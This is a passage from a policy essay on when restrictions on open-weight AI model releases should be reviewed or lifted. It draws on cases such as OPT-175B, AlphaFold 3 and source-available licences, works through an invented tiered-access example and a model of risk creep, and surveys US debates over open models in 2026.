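In the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.ai recommend that developers re-test the affected parts of a model after any material change in its training data, post-training methods, architecture, ability to use tools or mode of release. They call these changes "delta evaluation triggers". Moving a model from a vetted tier to open download changes its mode of release, so it would require a new test.

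All of these triggers concern the developer's own model, so they do not include another company's open release, even though that could immediately change the marginal risk of a restricted model. Concordia AI and Z.ai also ask developers to review periodically whether the trend in capabilities has shifted the right threshold for release. They worry about small increases in risk adding up over many releases, so the review could just as well lead to stricter rules. They do not say how often developers should hold the review or how anyone could appeal, and no restriction expires if a developer skips it.

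*Beyond the Binary*, dated July 2025 and posted as a preprint in February 2026, has even less on reassessment. Özcan and colleagues want developers to open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can manage its risks, which puts the burden of proof on the case for opening. They also say that tiered access can "evolve", for example if better ways of tracing models make wider release safer. They don't say when a model's tier should be reviewed, what would trigger a review, who would carry it out or when the tier would expire.

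One possible template for a standing reviewer is the scientific board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which regularly assesses whether advances in chemistry affect compliance with the organisation's treaty. Özcan and colleagues suggest that AI safety institutes build a similar body, which would keep safety evaluations up to date but have no power to move a model between tiers.

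Casper and colleagues treat staged deployment as a way to learn about a model before its full release. They discuss technical methods but give no timetable or procedure for moving to the next stage. Developers of open models rarely report using stages. Casper and colleagues found no mention of staged deployment in the technical reports for Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3, gpt-oss or Nemotron-Nano.

### OPT-175B and its open rival

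On 3 May 2022 Meta announced the language model OPT-175B, which *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) found comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3. Anyone could download most of the smaller versions, but Meta gave out OPT-175B's weights only to researchers in academia, government, civil society and industry laboratories who requested them.

Meta's stated reasons for giving OPT-175B a non-commercial licence were mostly about safety. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) presents the licence as a way to prevent misuse. Zhang and colleagues reported that the model readily produced toxic text, called the technology premature for commercial use, and wanted researchers to measure its faults first. The licence also stopped other companies from building products on Meta's work, but Meta did not give that as a reason.

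An open rival, BLOOM, appeared on 12 July, ten weeks after the announcement. It was the work of more than 1,000 researchers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers open-source neural network with 176B parameters* (2022). Hugging Face's *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model* said that any person or institution could use it after agreeing to its licence, which prohibited 13 kinds of use.

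Whether BLOOM was comparable to Meta's model depends on the test. *BLOOM* (2022) compares the two on seven English tasks. BLOOM was generally behind when the models were given no worked example. With one example, it was ahead on four tasks and level on the other three. But average scores on five of the seven tasks were close to chance, so those tasks could hardly show which model was better. None of the seven tasks measured toxic text, which was one of Meta's main concerns.

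Meta had no rule requiring it to look into any of this. Two weeks after BLOOM came out, Meta AI's *Applications of Meta's OPT-175B* (2022) reported more than 4,500 requests for access. Meta had approved 668 entities in 49 countries and was still screening every request by hand. The post did not mention BLOOM. Meta wrote that it would refine its approach before considering access beyond research, but gave no date or condition. Meta could have set one in advance, because Zhang and colleagues had noted in May that the group behind BLOOM planned to open very large models.

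Meta's restriction on the OPT-175B weights seems to have stopped mattering without anyone deciding to end it. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, lists OPT's code repository as archived and last updated in April 2024. An undated Hugging Face user page, *OPT 175B NumPy*, describes converting the weights to another format, which suggests that copies had spread beyond Meta's request process.

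### AlphaFold 3 and its reimplementations

Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs restricted AlphaFold 3 to protect Isomorphic's commercial use of the model to develop drugs. When they introduced it in May 2024, scientists could use it only through a website. According to IndiaAI, the site limited the number and types of predictions and did not let scientists predict how proteins behave in the presence of potential drugs. Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind told Nature that the company wanted to give scientists access without "compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery", as quoted in ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*.

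Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's code and weights on 11 November 2024 (The Decoder, *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use*, 2024), but only for non-commercial use. By then the start-up Chai Discovery had published a similar model, Chai-1. Later that month, MIT researchers published Boltz-1 under a licence that allows commercial use and reported that it was about as accurate as AlphaFold 3.

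Two years later, Google DeepMind has loosened the terms for the code but not for the weights. Its repository page now offers the code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use, but the request form for the weights still lists the older, non-commercial licence for the code. The weights remain closed to companies. Approved researchers may share the files only within their own organisation, and nobody may use the model's output to train a similar model. Each copy of the weights contains an identifier tied to the request. Neither page mentions a review or an end date.

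A safety review prompted by Boltz-1 would have achieved little, because the stated purpose of restricting AlphaFold 3 was to protect a business. A drug company could use Boltz-1 instead, but Isomorphic still had reason not to help competitors. Whoever imposes a restriction should therefore record the reason at the start. A comparable open model weakens a safety reason for restricting weights. A company protecting its revenue may be entitled to keep its weights private, but it should not present the restriction as a safety measure.

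### Software licences with a change date

Some software companies already use restrictions that end automatically. Under the Business Source License, which the database company MariaDB introduced, a company publishes its source code but limits commercial use. Each version switches to an open-source licence chosen in advance, on a set date no more than four years after that version is published. The Functional Source License, from the software company Sentry, shortens the wait to two years.

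These licences are sunset rules that cannot be renewed. The change happens automatically, and the company cannot cancel it for a version it has already published. xAI's promise to open Grok 3, by contrast, depended on xAI publishing the files. Each version has its own change date, so a company can always keep its newest version restricted while older ones become open.

A change date stays the same even if an open rival appears sooner. In August 2023, HashiCorp moved its Terraform software to the Business Source License, with each new version due to become open after four years. Within weeks, other developers had started OpenTofu, an open alternative built from the last version under the old licence. HashiCorp's first restricted versions were still due to open in 2027.

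The comparison with withheld weights is limited because everyone can read the source code from the first day. The change date gives people legal permission to do something they were already able to do, whereas publishing weights gives them a new ability. A change date would therefore suit AlphaFold 3 better than a model withheld for safety. Thousands of scientists could already hold its weights lawfully, and a clause in the terms could let them share the files and use them commercially from a given day without further action by Google DeepMind.

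### A biology model on a hub

To see how the designs could work together, suppose Marlow, the fictional company from earlier sections, has built a model that predicts how mutations help a virus escape immunity. Vaccine designers want to use it, but it could also help someone worsen an outbreak. Marlow deposits the weights with a model hub, which lets 60 vetted laboratories run the model on the hub's machines. All the numbers are invented.

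The comparison test has 400 tasks, with answers from unpublished laboratory work. The assessor gives Marlow's model and the best downloadable models the same tools, fine-tuning budget and number of attempts, with safeguards removed, and then calculates

r = (tasks that Marlow's model solves and no downloadable model solves) / 400

This fraction measures what Marlow's model would add for someone who already has all the others. The hub sets its limits on r before anyone sees a result:

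| Step | Who can use the model | Requirement | Can the hub undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vetted laboratories, on the hub's machines | Starting point | Yes |
| 2 | Any researcher with a verified identity and employer, on the hub's machines | Best estimate of r is 15% or less | Yes |
| 3 | Vetted laboratories, which can download marked copies | Upper end of the 95% range for r is 10% or less | Only if no copy leaks |
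| 4 | Everyone, by open download | Upper end is 5% or less at two scheduled reviews in a row | No |

The burden of proof also differs between steps. Step 2 needs only a best estimate, so it can proceed despite remaining doubt, while steps 3 and 4 use the upper end of the range, so doubt keeps the weights on the hub. Steps 1 and 2 resemble the sandboxes that Özcan and colleagues recommend, and the marked copies in step 3 follow Google DeepMind's practice. The hub could instead try split deployment, Casper and colleagues' term for letting users run part of the model themselves while the rest stays on a server. They warn that attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part if it is small.

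Scheduled reviews take place every six months. Anyone can also report a new downloadable model that equals Marlow's on a public biology test, and the assessor then has 30 days to compare the two models. The assessor is a government institute that has both sets of weights and takes no money from Marlow or the hub.

Marlow, a public-health agency or any researcher whom the hub has refused can appeal within 21 days to three specialists who had no part in the test. The specialists can order a new test but can't change the limits. Wider access on the hub's machines goes ahead during an appeal, but any release of weights waits until the appeal ends. If a scheduled review doesn't happen, access moves to step 2 and no further until a review takes place.

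### The year in which a rival appears

In month five, another developer publishes the weights of a biology model, and a laboratory reports it to the hub. The assessor finishes the comparison in month six, when the first scheduled review is also due. Marlow's model solves 240 of the 400 tasks (60%), and the rival solves 232 (58%). By average score, the two models look about equal.

The two models solve somewhat different tasks, however. Both solve 192, the rival alone solves 40 and Marlow's alone solves 48. That makes r 12%, with a 95% range of about 9% to 16%. Someone who already had the rival could solve about a fifth more tasks by adding Marlow's model. The hub opens step 2 but does not release the weights.

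A hospital laboratory appeals. It needs to download the weights because it can't send patient data off-site, and it argues that the assessor fine-tuned the rival model less thoroughly than Marlow's. The specialists agree and order a new test. In month eight, r comes out at 9%, with a range of about 7% to 12%. The hospital was right about the test, but the upper end of the range is still above the 10% limit for step 3.

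In month ten, someone publishes an improved version of the rival. At the scheduled review in month twelve, only 20 tasks remain that Marlow's model alone can solve. That makes r 5%, with a range of about 3% to 8%, and the hospital gets a marked copy. Open download can't happen before month 24, because the upper end of that range is above 5% and the rule requires two passes in a row.

The hospital has waited seven months since the rival appeared, which is a drawback of the rule. Scheduled reviews without the trigger would have led to the same result here, because the rival appeared just before a review. If it had appeared in month seven, the trigger would have brought the first comparison forward by about four months.

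### Errors in each direction

Suppose the result in month six was wrong because someone had leaked the tasks and the rival's developer had trained on them. The true value of r was 35%. The hub has since let in many more researchers, and one of them could get help that no downloadable model offers. But the hub has kept records of what they did. At the review in month twelve, the assessor uses fresh tasks, finds the mistake and returns the model to step 1. The hub can't take back the answers it has given, but the exposure is limited to six months of supervised use. If the result in month six had led directly to open download, nobody could have recalled the copies once the assessor found the mistake.

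Suppose the assessor made the opposite mistake and reported an r of 30% when it was actually 12%. Researchers outside the 60 laboratories would remain without access until an appeal or the next review. Meanwhile, they could download the rival, which solves 58% of the tasks compared with 60% for Marlow's model, so most of them would lose little.

Keeping a restriction too long therefore tends to do the least harm when the case for lifting it is strongest. It can do more harm if the rival model needs hardware that few laboratories have, or if researchers want to study Marlow's model itself. Some researchers wanted to study OPT-175B, for example, and BLOOM could not replace it for that purpose. The harm also grows if nobody corrects the mistake, so the rule needs reviews as well as caution.

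### What should happen when a restriction expires

Expiry can open the weights to everyone, or it can move the model to a wider vetted tier. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the panel fails to hold any given review, because members resign or the funding is late. Over three years of six-monthly reviews, the chance of at least one lapse is

1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%

If a lapse opens the weights to everyone, there is nearly an even chance that an administrative failure will permanently end the restriction, whatever the tests would have shown. Anyone who wanted the weights published would only have to stop the panel from meeting once.

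If a lapse moves the model to step 2, the model stays there until the next successful review, usually for six months. It then spends about 10% of the time in a wider tier than anyone chose, though the hub still controls the weights. Expiry is useful because it pushes Marlow to make sure reviews happen, and most of that pressure remains because Marlow still loses some control over access whenever a review is missed.

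This arrangement depends on whether the hub can safely run the model for more people. If it cannot check identities or monitor use, step 2 may add more risk than the table shows, and access should open to a smaller group when the restriction lapses. Full publication on expiry makes more sense when the restriction was purely commercial and an independent assessor has already found the weights safe to release.

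## How such rules drift toward opening everything or closing everything

A developer or regulator can apply a rule carefully every time and still, after many decisions, reach a result nobody would have chosen at the start. Some critics of marginal-risk rules fear that these rules will gradually open everything, while some critics of restrictions fear that restrictions will gradually close everything. Both groups are worried about a ratchet, a process that moves easily in one direction and rarely reverses.

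### How small additions build up

The argument that restrictions drift toward full openness has three premises:

1. A developer may publish a model's weights if doing so adds little to the risk from models already available.
2. Once published, the model counts as available, so the next developer compares its own model with a riskier world.
3. Nobody can withdraw published weights.

If these hold, total risk can keep rising even though every developer obeys the rule. Suppose analysts expect 50 serious attacks a year, and a developer may publish any model that raises the current figure by no more than 10%. Ten developers in turn each publish a slightly stronger model and use the whole allowance. Attackers always use the strongest model. The numbers are invented:

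| Release | Attacks per year afterwards | Added by this release | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | 5.0 | 10% |
| 2 | 60.5 | 5.5 | 21% |
| 3 | 66.6 | 6.1 | 33% |
| 4 | 73.2 | 6.7 | 46% |
| 5 | 80.5 | 7.3 | 61% |
| 6 | 88.6 | 8.1 | 77% |
| 7 | 97.4 | 8.9 | 95% |
| 8 | 107.2 | 9.7 | 114% |
| 9 | 117.9 | 10.7 | 136% |
| 10 | 129.7 | 11.8 | 159% |

Each developer truthfully reports an increase of 10%, but the tenth release adds more than twice as many attacks as the first. Limiting each release to five extra attacks would prevent the compounding, though ten releases would still double the total. A developer can also get around either limit by splitting a large increase across several releases. Three successive versions that add 10% each all pass the test, even though a single model that added 30% would fail it.

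The argument shows only that risk can rise, not that it will. Published weights can't be withdrawn, but the harm people can do with them may fall as defenders adapt. If defenders cut the expected number of attacks by 6% after each release, the total after ten releases is about 70 instead of 130, and a cut of about 9% would cancel the increase. Much of the disagreement about this ratchet is therefore about whether defenders can keep up.

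The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls this accumulation "risk creep". Williams and colleagues compare it to a frog that fails to notice the water heating up, because each company can reasonably judge its own contribution small. They also describe a faster route, in which one developer abandons a safety norm and the others lower their safeguards to stay competitive, so the least responsible developer sets the standard for everyone. In the example, a developer that ignored the rule and doubled the expected attacks to 100 would also double the number that the 10% rule allows everyone else.

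Someone can detect the slow route by adding up the total, but that would not stop the fast one. Williams and colleagues think the fast route is possible unless a government or regulator can intervene. The slow route may also provoke less public opposition, at least until an incident draws attention to it.

### Why restrictions can outlast their purpose

A restriction without an end date stays in force until someone lifts it, and the people who could lift it may have little reason to. An official who opens a model will be blamed if an attack follows, but if the official keeps it closed and a small company misses a flaw the model would have found, probably nobody will connect the missed flaw to that decision.

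Suppose lifting a restriction would bring 20 units of benefit and a 5% chance of a disaster that does 100 units of harm. The expected gain is 20 − 5 = 15, so the public would be better off without the restriction. An official who gets full blame for a disaster but credit for only a fifth of the benefit weighs 4 units of credit against 5 units of expected blame, and so keeps the restriction.

This reasoning is plausible, but it didn't predict that the American government would lift its export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, after 18 days. Security leaders complained publicly about losing tools they were using. Officials probably face much less pressure over people who never had access, since those people often don't know what they are missing.

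### A rule under which nobody leads

Open models could fall behind even if officials were fearless and every review took place on time. Suppose a developer may publish a model's weights only if an equally capable open-weight model already exists. A developer that follows this rule can never raise the highest capability available in open-weight models, because each model it publishes can at most match the best one already available.

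Only developers that don't follow the rule can move it. Suppose Marlow, the fictional company from earlier sections, and all its competitors but one adopt the rule. Their best closed models improve by 10 points a quarter, and the remaining developer publishes models that are 20 points behind:

| Quarter | Best closed model | Open frontier if the remaining developer keeps publishing | Open frontier if it stops after quarter 1 |
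|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 130 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 140 | 120 | 110 |
| 3 | 150 | 130 | 110 |
| 4 | 160 | 140 | 110 |

As long as that developer keeps publishing, open models stay six months behind. If it stops, the lag grows by three months every quarter and reaches fifteen months by quarter 4, because every other developer is waiting for someone else to publish first.

A cautious person would want neither outcome. In the third column, the rule hardly slows the spread of capability, but it ensures that the leading open model always comes from the developer that rejected the rule. In the last column, open models stop improving, even in harmless abilities. That outcome requires every capable developer in the world to comply, so it seems unlikely unless governments agree on a halt.

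The releases of 2026 look rather like the third column. The Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai advanced the open frontier, while Meta's Muse Spark Open and Amazon's Ergo were behind it when released. This is weak evidence that American companies follow such a rule, even informally, because a company that sells closed models also has commercial reasons to open only weaker ones.

Allowing each release to add a little would let careful developers take the lead rather than leave it to others, but the increases would accumulate, as in the ten-release example, with no ceiling on the total. One option is to forbid increases only in the dangerous ability. Marlow could then publish the best open translation model as long as it was no better at hacking than existing open models. That works when the abilities can be separated, but it is much harder for programming, since a model that is good at writing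 software is likely to be good at finding its flaws.

### Brooks's case against a permanent gap

In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Ben Brooks argued against keeping open models less capable than closed ones. OpenAI had just released gpt-oss, which was less capable than its own best models, and Meta had suggested that it might keep its most capable future models closed. Brooks thought the companies were converging on an unspoken consensus that only models behind the frontier should be open.

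Brooks argues that if frontier models become essential to the economy, such a gap would leave every business and public agency renting them from a handful of companies, which Brooks calls "digital feudalism". Renters cannot inspect or freely adapt a model, and they must trust the provider with their data. Brooks also expects licensing and liability laws to burden open developers most, who cannot control what others do with their weights. Exemptions for small models don't solve this, because a developer loses the exemption just as its model approaches the frontier.

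Brooks would therefore permit powerful open models by default. A government could restrict one only if evidence made it reasonably confident that the model posed an unacceptable risk that a less burdensome measure could not reduce. If necessary, the government could also require developers to get an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with a government institute and document their reasons for releasing the model.

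The argument about dependence is convincing if the gap is large or growing, but less so if the gap is about four months, since a business that can wait that long doesn't need to rent at all. Brooks himself reports that developers had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama, so open models can evidently be very useful without being the best available.

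The demand for confident evidence is harder to accept, because an uncertain estimate may understate the danger as well as overstate it, and Brooks acknowledges that nobody may be able to withdraw a model if its dangers emerge after release. Brooks also wrote in August 2025 that the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages", a claim that became much harder to defend when Claude Mythos Preview appeared eight months later. The lack of visible disaster after Z.ai published GLM-5.3 somewhat supports Brooks's wider view that other defences still work.

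Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* makes a similar case against national bans by comparing AI models with electric cars. It argues that American tariffs on Chinese cars raised prices and reduced choice at home, while Chinese manufacturers came to dominate markets elsewhere. The comparison is useful for thinking about competition but less useful for security, because a tariff can keep most foreign cars off American roads, while a ban on business use of a model doesn't stop a criminal from downloading it.

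### Washington's change of course in 2026

The Biden administration had already considered restricting open models. O'Brien reported in July 2024, in *White House says no need to restrict open-source AI for now*, that the administration saw no need for restrictions at the time.

In 2025 parts of the Trump administration tried to limit the use of Chinese open models. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), the Commerce Department considered putting Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would have cut off American access without a licence. The White House considered allowing companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who did not want regulation to stifle innovation blocked all of these efforts.

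Pressure to restrict open models returned in the summer of 2026. On 12 July, Lambert's newsletter Interconnects predicted that the government would most likely ban or indefinitely delay open models above some level of capability. Moonshot released Kimi K3 four days later, and calls for a ban grew louder. In Lawfare's view on 24 July, the administration had settled its internal debate against Chinese open models. The options included sanctions and a ban on American cloud companies dealing with the developers, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

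Eleven days later, on 4 August, the White House told developers that its new testing programme, which lets them voluntarily give the government a closed model for up to 30 days before release, would leave out open-weight models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework explicitly disclaims any restriction on open models after release. The same day, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said the administration wanted the whole world to adopt American open-source AI. He also said conventional regulations would be obsolete within 48 hours, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

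The exemption could help companies that are trying to catch up, but it also seems to exclude the models that worry Washington most, as Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) pointed out. A voluntary programme would probably have missed many of those models anyway, since Chinese developers have little reason to seek the American government's approval. The exemption may not last, because officials were already considering extending the framework to open models, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026).

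Since then the government has looked for milder measures. In September, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) described legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that, by mid-October, the government had not put any Chinese developer of open models on the Entity List for allegedly copying American models. Zhou does, however, count bans on government purchasing among the narrower restrictions taking shape.

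In November officials were discussing a plan to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) gives the example of Airbnb, which uses Qwen in customer service and would have to say so on its website. The debate continues, and on 2 December a software industry group urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

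### The industry letter and Anthropic's reply

The most visible opposition to a ban was an open letter dated 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 200 organisations eventually signed it, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI. It argues that open weights lower costs, increase competition and free customers from depending on one provider. It also argues that defenders need models comparable to attackers' models, and that a few closed models would be single points of failure.

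The letter concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace, but it opposes "premature restrictions" and calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". It doesn't specify what evidence would make a restriction timely. If the evidence has to be harm that a published model has already caused, the restriction will come too late for that model. This is the weakest part of the letter, because it doesn't address the accumulation of releases that nobody can reverse.

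A ban would also cost many of the signatories money. Forlini (2026) notes in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that widely available models create more customers for Nvidia's chips and let companies such as Replit build products more cheaply. OpenAI sells closed models, but Forlini suggests it may fear government control over which models a company can offer.

Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a company post on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He argued that banning American businesses from using them would do nothing to stop misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted mandatory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

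Amodei disputed the letter's claim that broad access necessarily favours defenders. In biology, a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence could take years to produce and distribute. This objection to the general claim seems right, though it doesn't settle which side gains more in cybersecurity. Anthropic has its own interest here, since mandatory testing could slow competitors that release open models. The New York Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. That doesn't contradict Amodei's denial, because many restrictions fall short of a ban, and he openly supports limits on chip exports and on large-scale copying of American models.

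Brooks and Amodei would both accept testing before release, but they differ on whether the government should always require it. As of August, the American programme didn't test any open models.

### Whether 2026 shows a ratchet

In three weeks the US administration went from considering a ban to promoting American open models, and by November it was looking for ways to discourage the use of Chinese ones. Lobbying and relations with Beijing seem to explain these changes better than any new measurement of risk. Mozilla, which signed the industry letter, wrote accurately in September that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it", but the same administration had dropped similar ideas in 2025 and then returned to them.

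Access to closed models also loosened and tightened. The June export controls ended within three weeks, but in July *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the government had begun choosing which organisations could use new closed models. A White House official denied that the government approves companies' releases.

Moonshot, Z.ai, Meta and Amazon all added to the supply of published weights during the year, and nobody could withdraw any of them. This confirms a premise that hardly anyone disputes, but it doesn't show that total risk rose as much as the supply did, because defenders were also repairing software.

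So far there is little sign that one careless developer has led others to relax their safeguards, as Williams and colleagues fear. After GLM-5.3 came out, OpenAI added monitoring for its Astra model, and Anthropic kept vetting the users of Mythos. But only a few months have passed, and some companies could relax a safeguard without announcing it.

The year is an even weaker test of the drift toward closure, because the federal government adopted hardly any restrictions on open weights that could have persisted. Private restrictions may last longer, because the users they inconvenience are scattered and may not know each other, whereas a government ban brings hundreds of companies together in opposition. Google DeepMind still withholds AlphaFold 3's weights from companies two years after others published similar models.

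Opening can also become harder to reverse because people come to depend on open models. In November a joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already widely use Chinese open models, often in ways that are hard to track. According to its foreword, small American phone companies kept buying Huawei equipment after a congressional warning in 2012 because it was cheap and worked, and removing it later took years and billions of dollars. Replacing a model would probably be faster than replacing phone network equipment, but a government that waits will still face more opposition to a ban.

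### Remedies and the objections to them

Assessors could compare every new model with a baseline fixed at a past date. In the ten-release example, they would compare each model with the original 50 attacks and easily see the tenth model's 159% increase. But an eleventh model no stronger than the tenth would also fail, although it would add almost nothing. A fixed baseline prevents creep partly by keeping restrictions that no longer protect anyone. The Frontier Model Forum says companies may also be unable to sustain such a baseline without common industry or international standards.

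A cap on total added risk handles duplicates more sensibly. If the cap in the example were 75 attacks a year, the first four releases would fit under it and the fifth would not, but a copy of the fourth would still be allowed. However, nobody can measure the total nearly this precisely. A cap also rewards whoever publishes first, since the first four developers use up nearly the whole allowance, and a foreign developer that ignores the cap can use it up alone. Amodei thinks even safety testing would have to be global to be effective, and a cap would need at least as much agreement.

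In a more modest version, a public institute would estimate the total risk once a year and compare it with the level at a fixed date. The estimate would have no automatic consequences, so it wouldn't stop a release, but it would show slow increases in risk. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* similarly recommends that developers disclose more about risk factors and prepare to reduce the combined risk before it becomes unacceptable.

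OpenAI's policy is meant to prevent a race to the bottom by requiring the company's safeguards to stay more protective than those of the rival it cites. If two companies follow this rule, they can't undercut each other, but they can still follow a third company down. If the third company's safeguards fall from 5 to 2 on some scale, a company that stays one step above it can go from 6 to 3. A fixed minimum would stop the decline, but a company that kept to it would carry a burden that its careless rival did not.

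Restrictions that expire counter the drift toward closing everything. They are fairly safe if a lapse only widens access to a hosted service. But renewal can become a formality. The official who compared 4 with 5 would make the same comparison every year and renew the restriction every time. A sunset rule changes that decision only if it also changes what the official has to count, for example by requiring a published estimate of what users lost while the restriction was in force.
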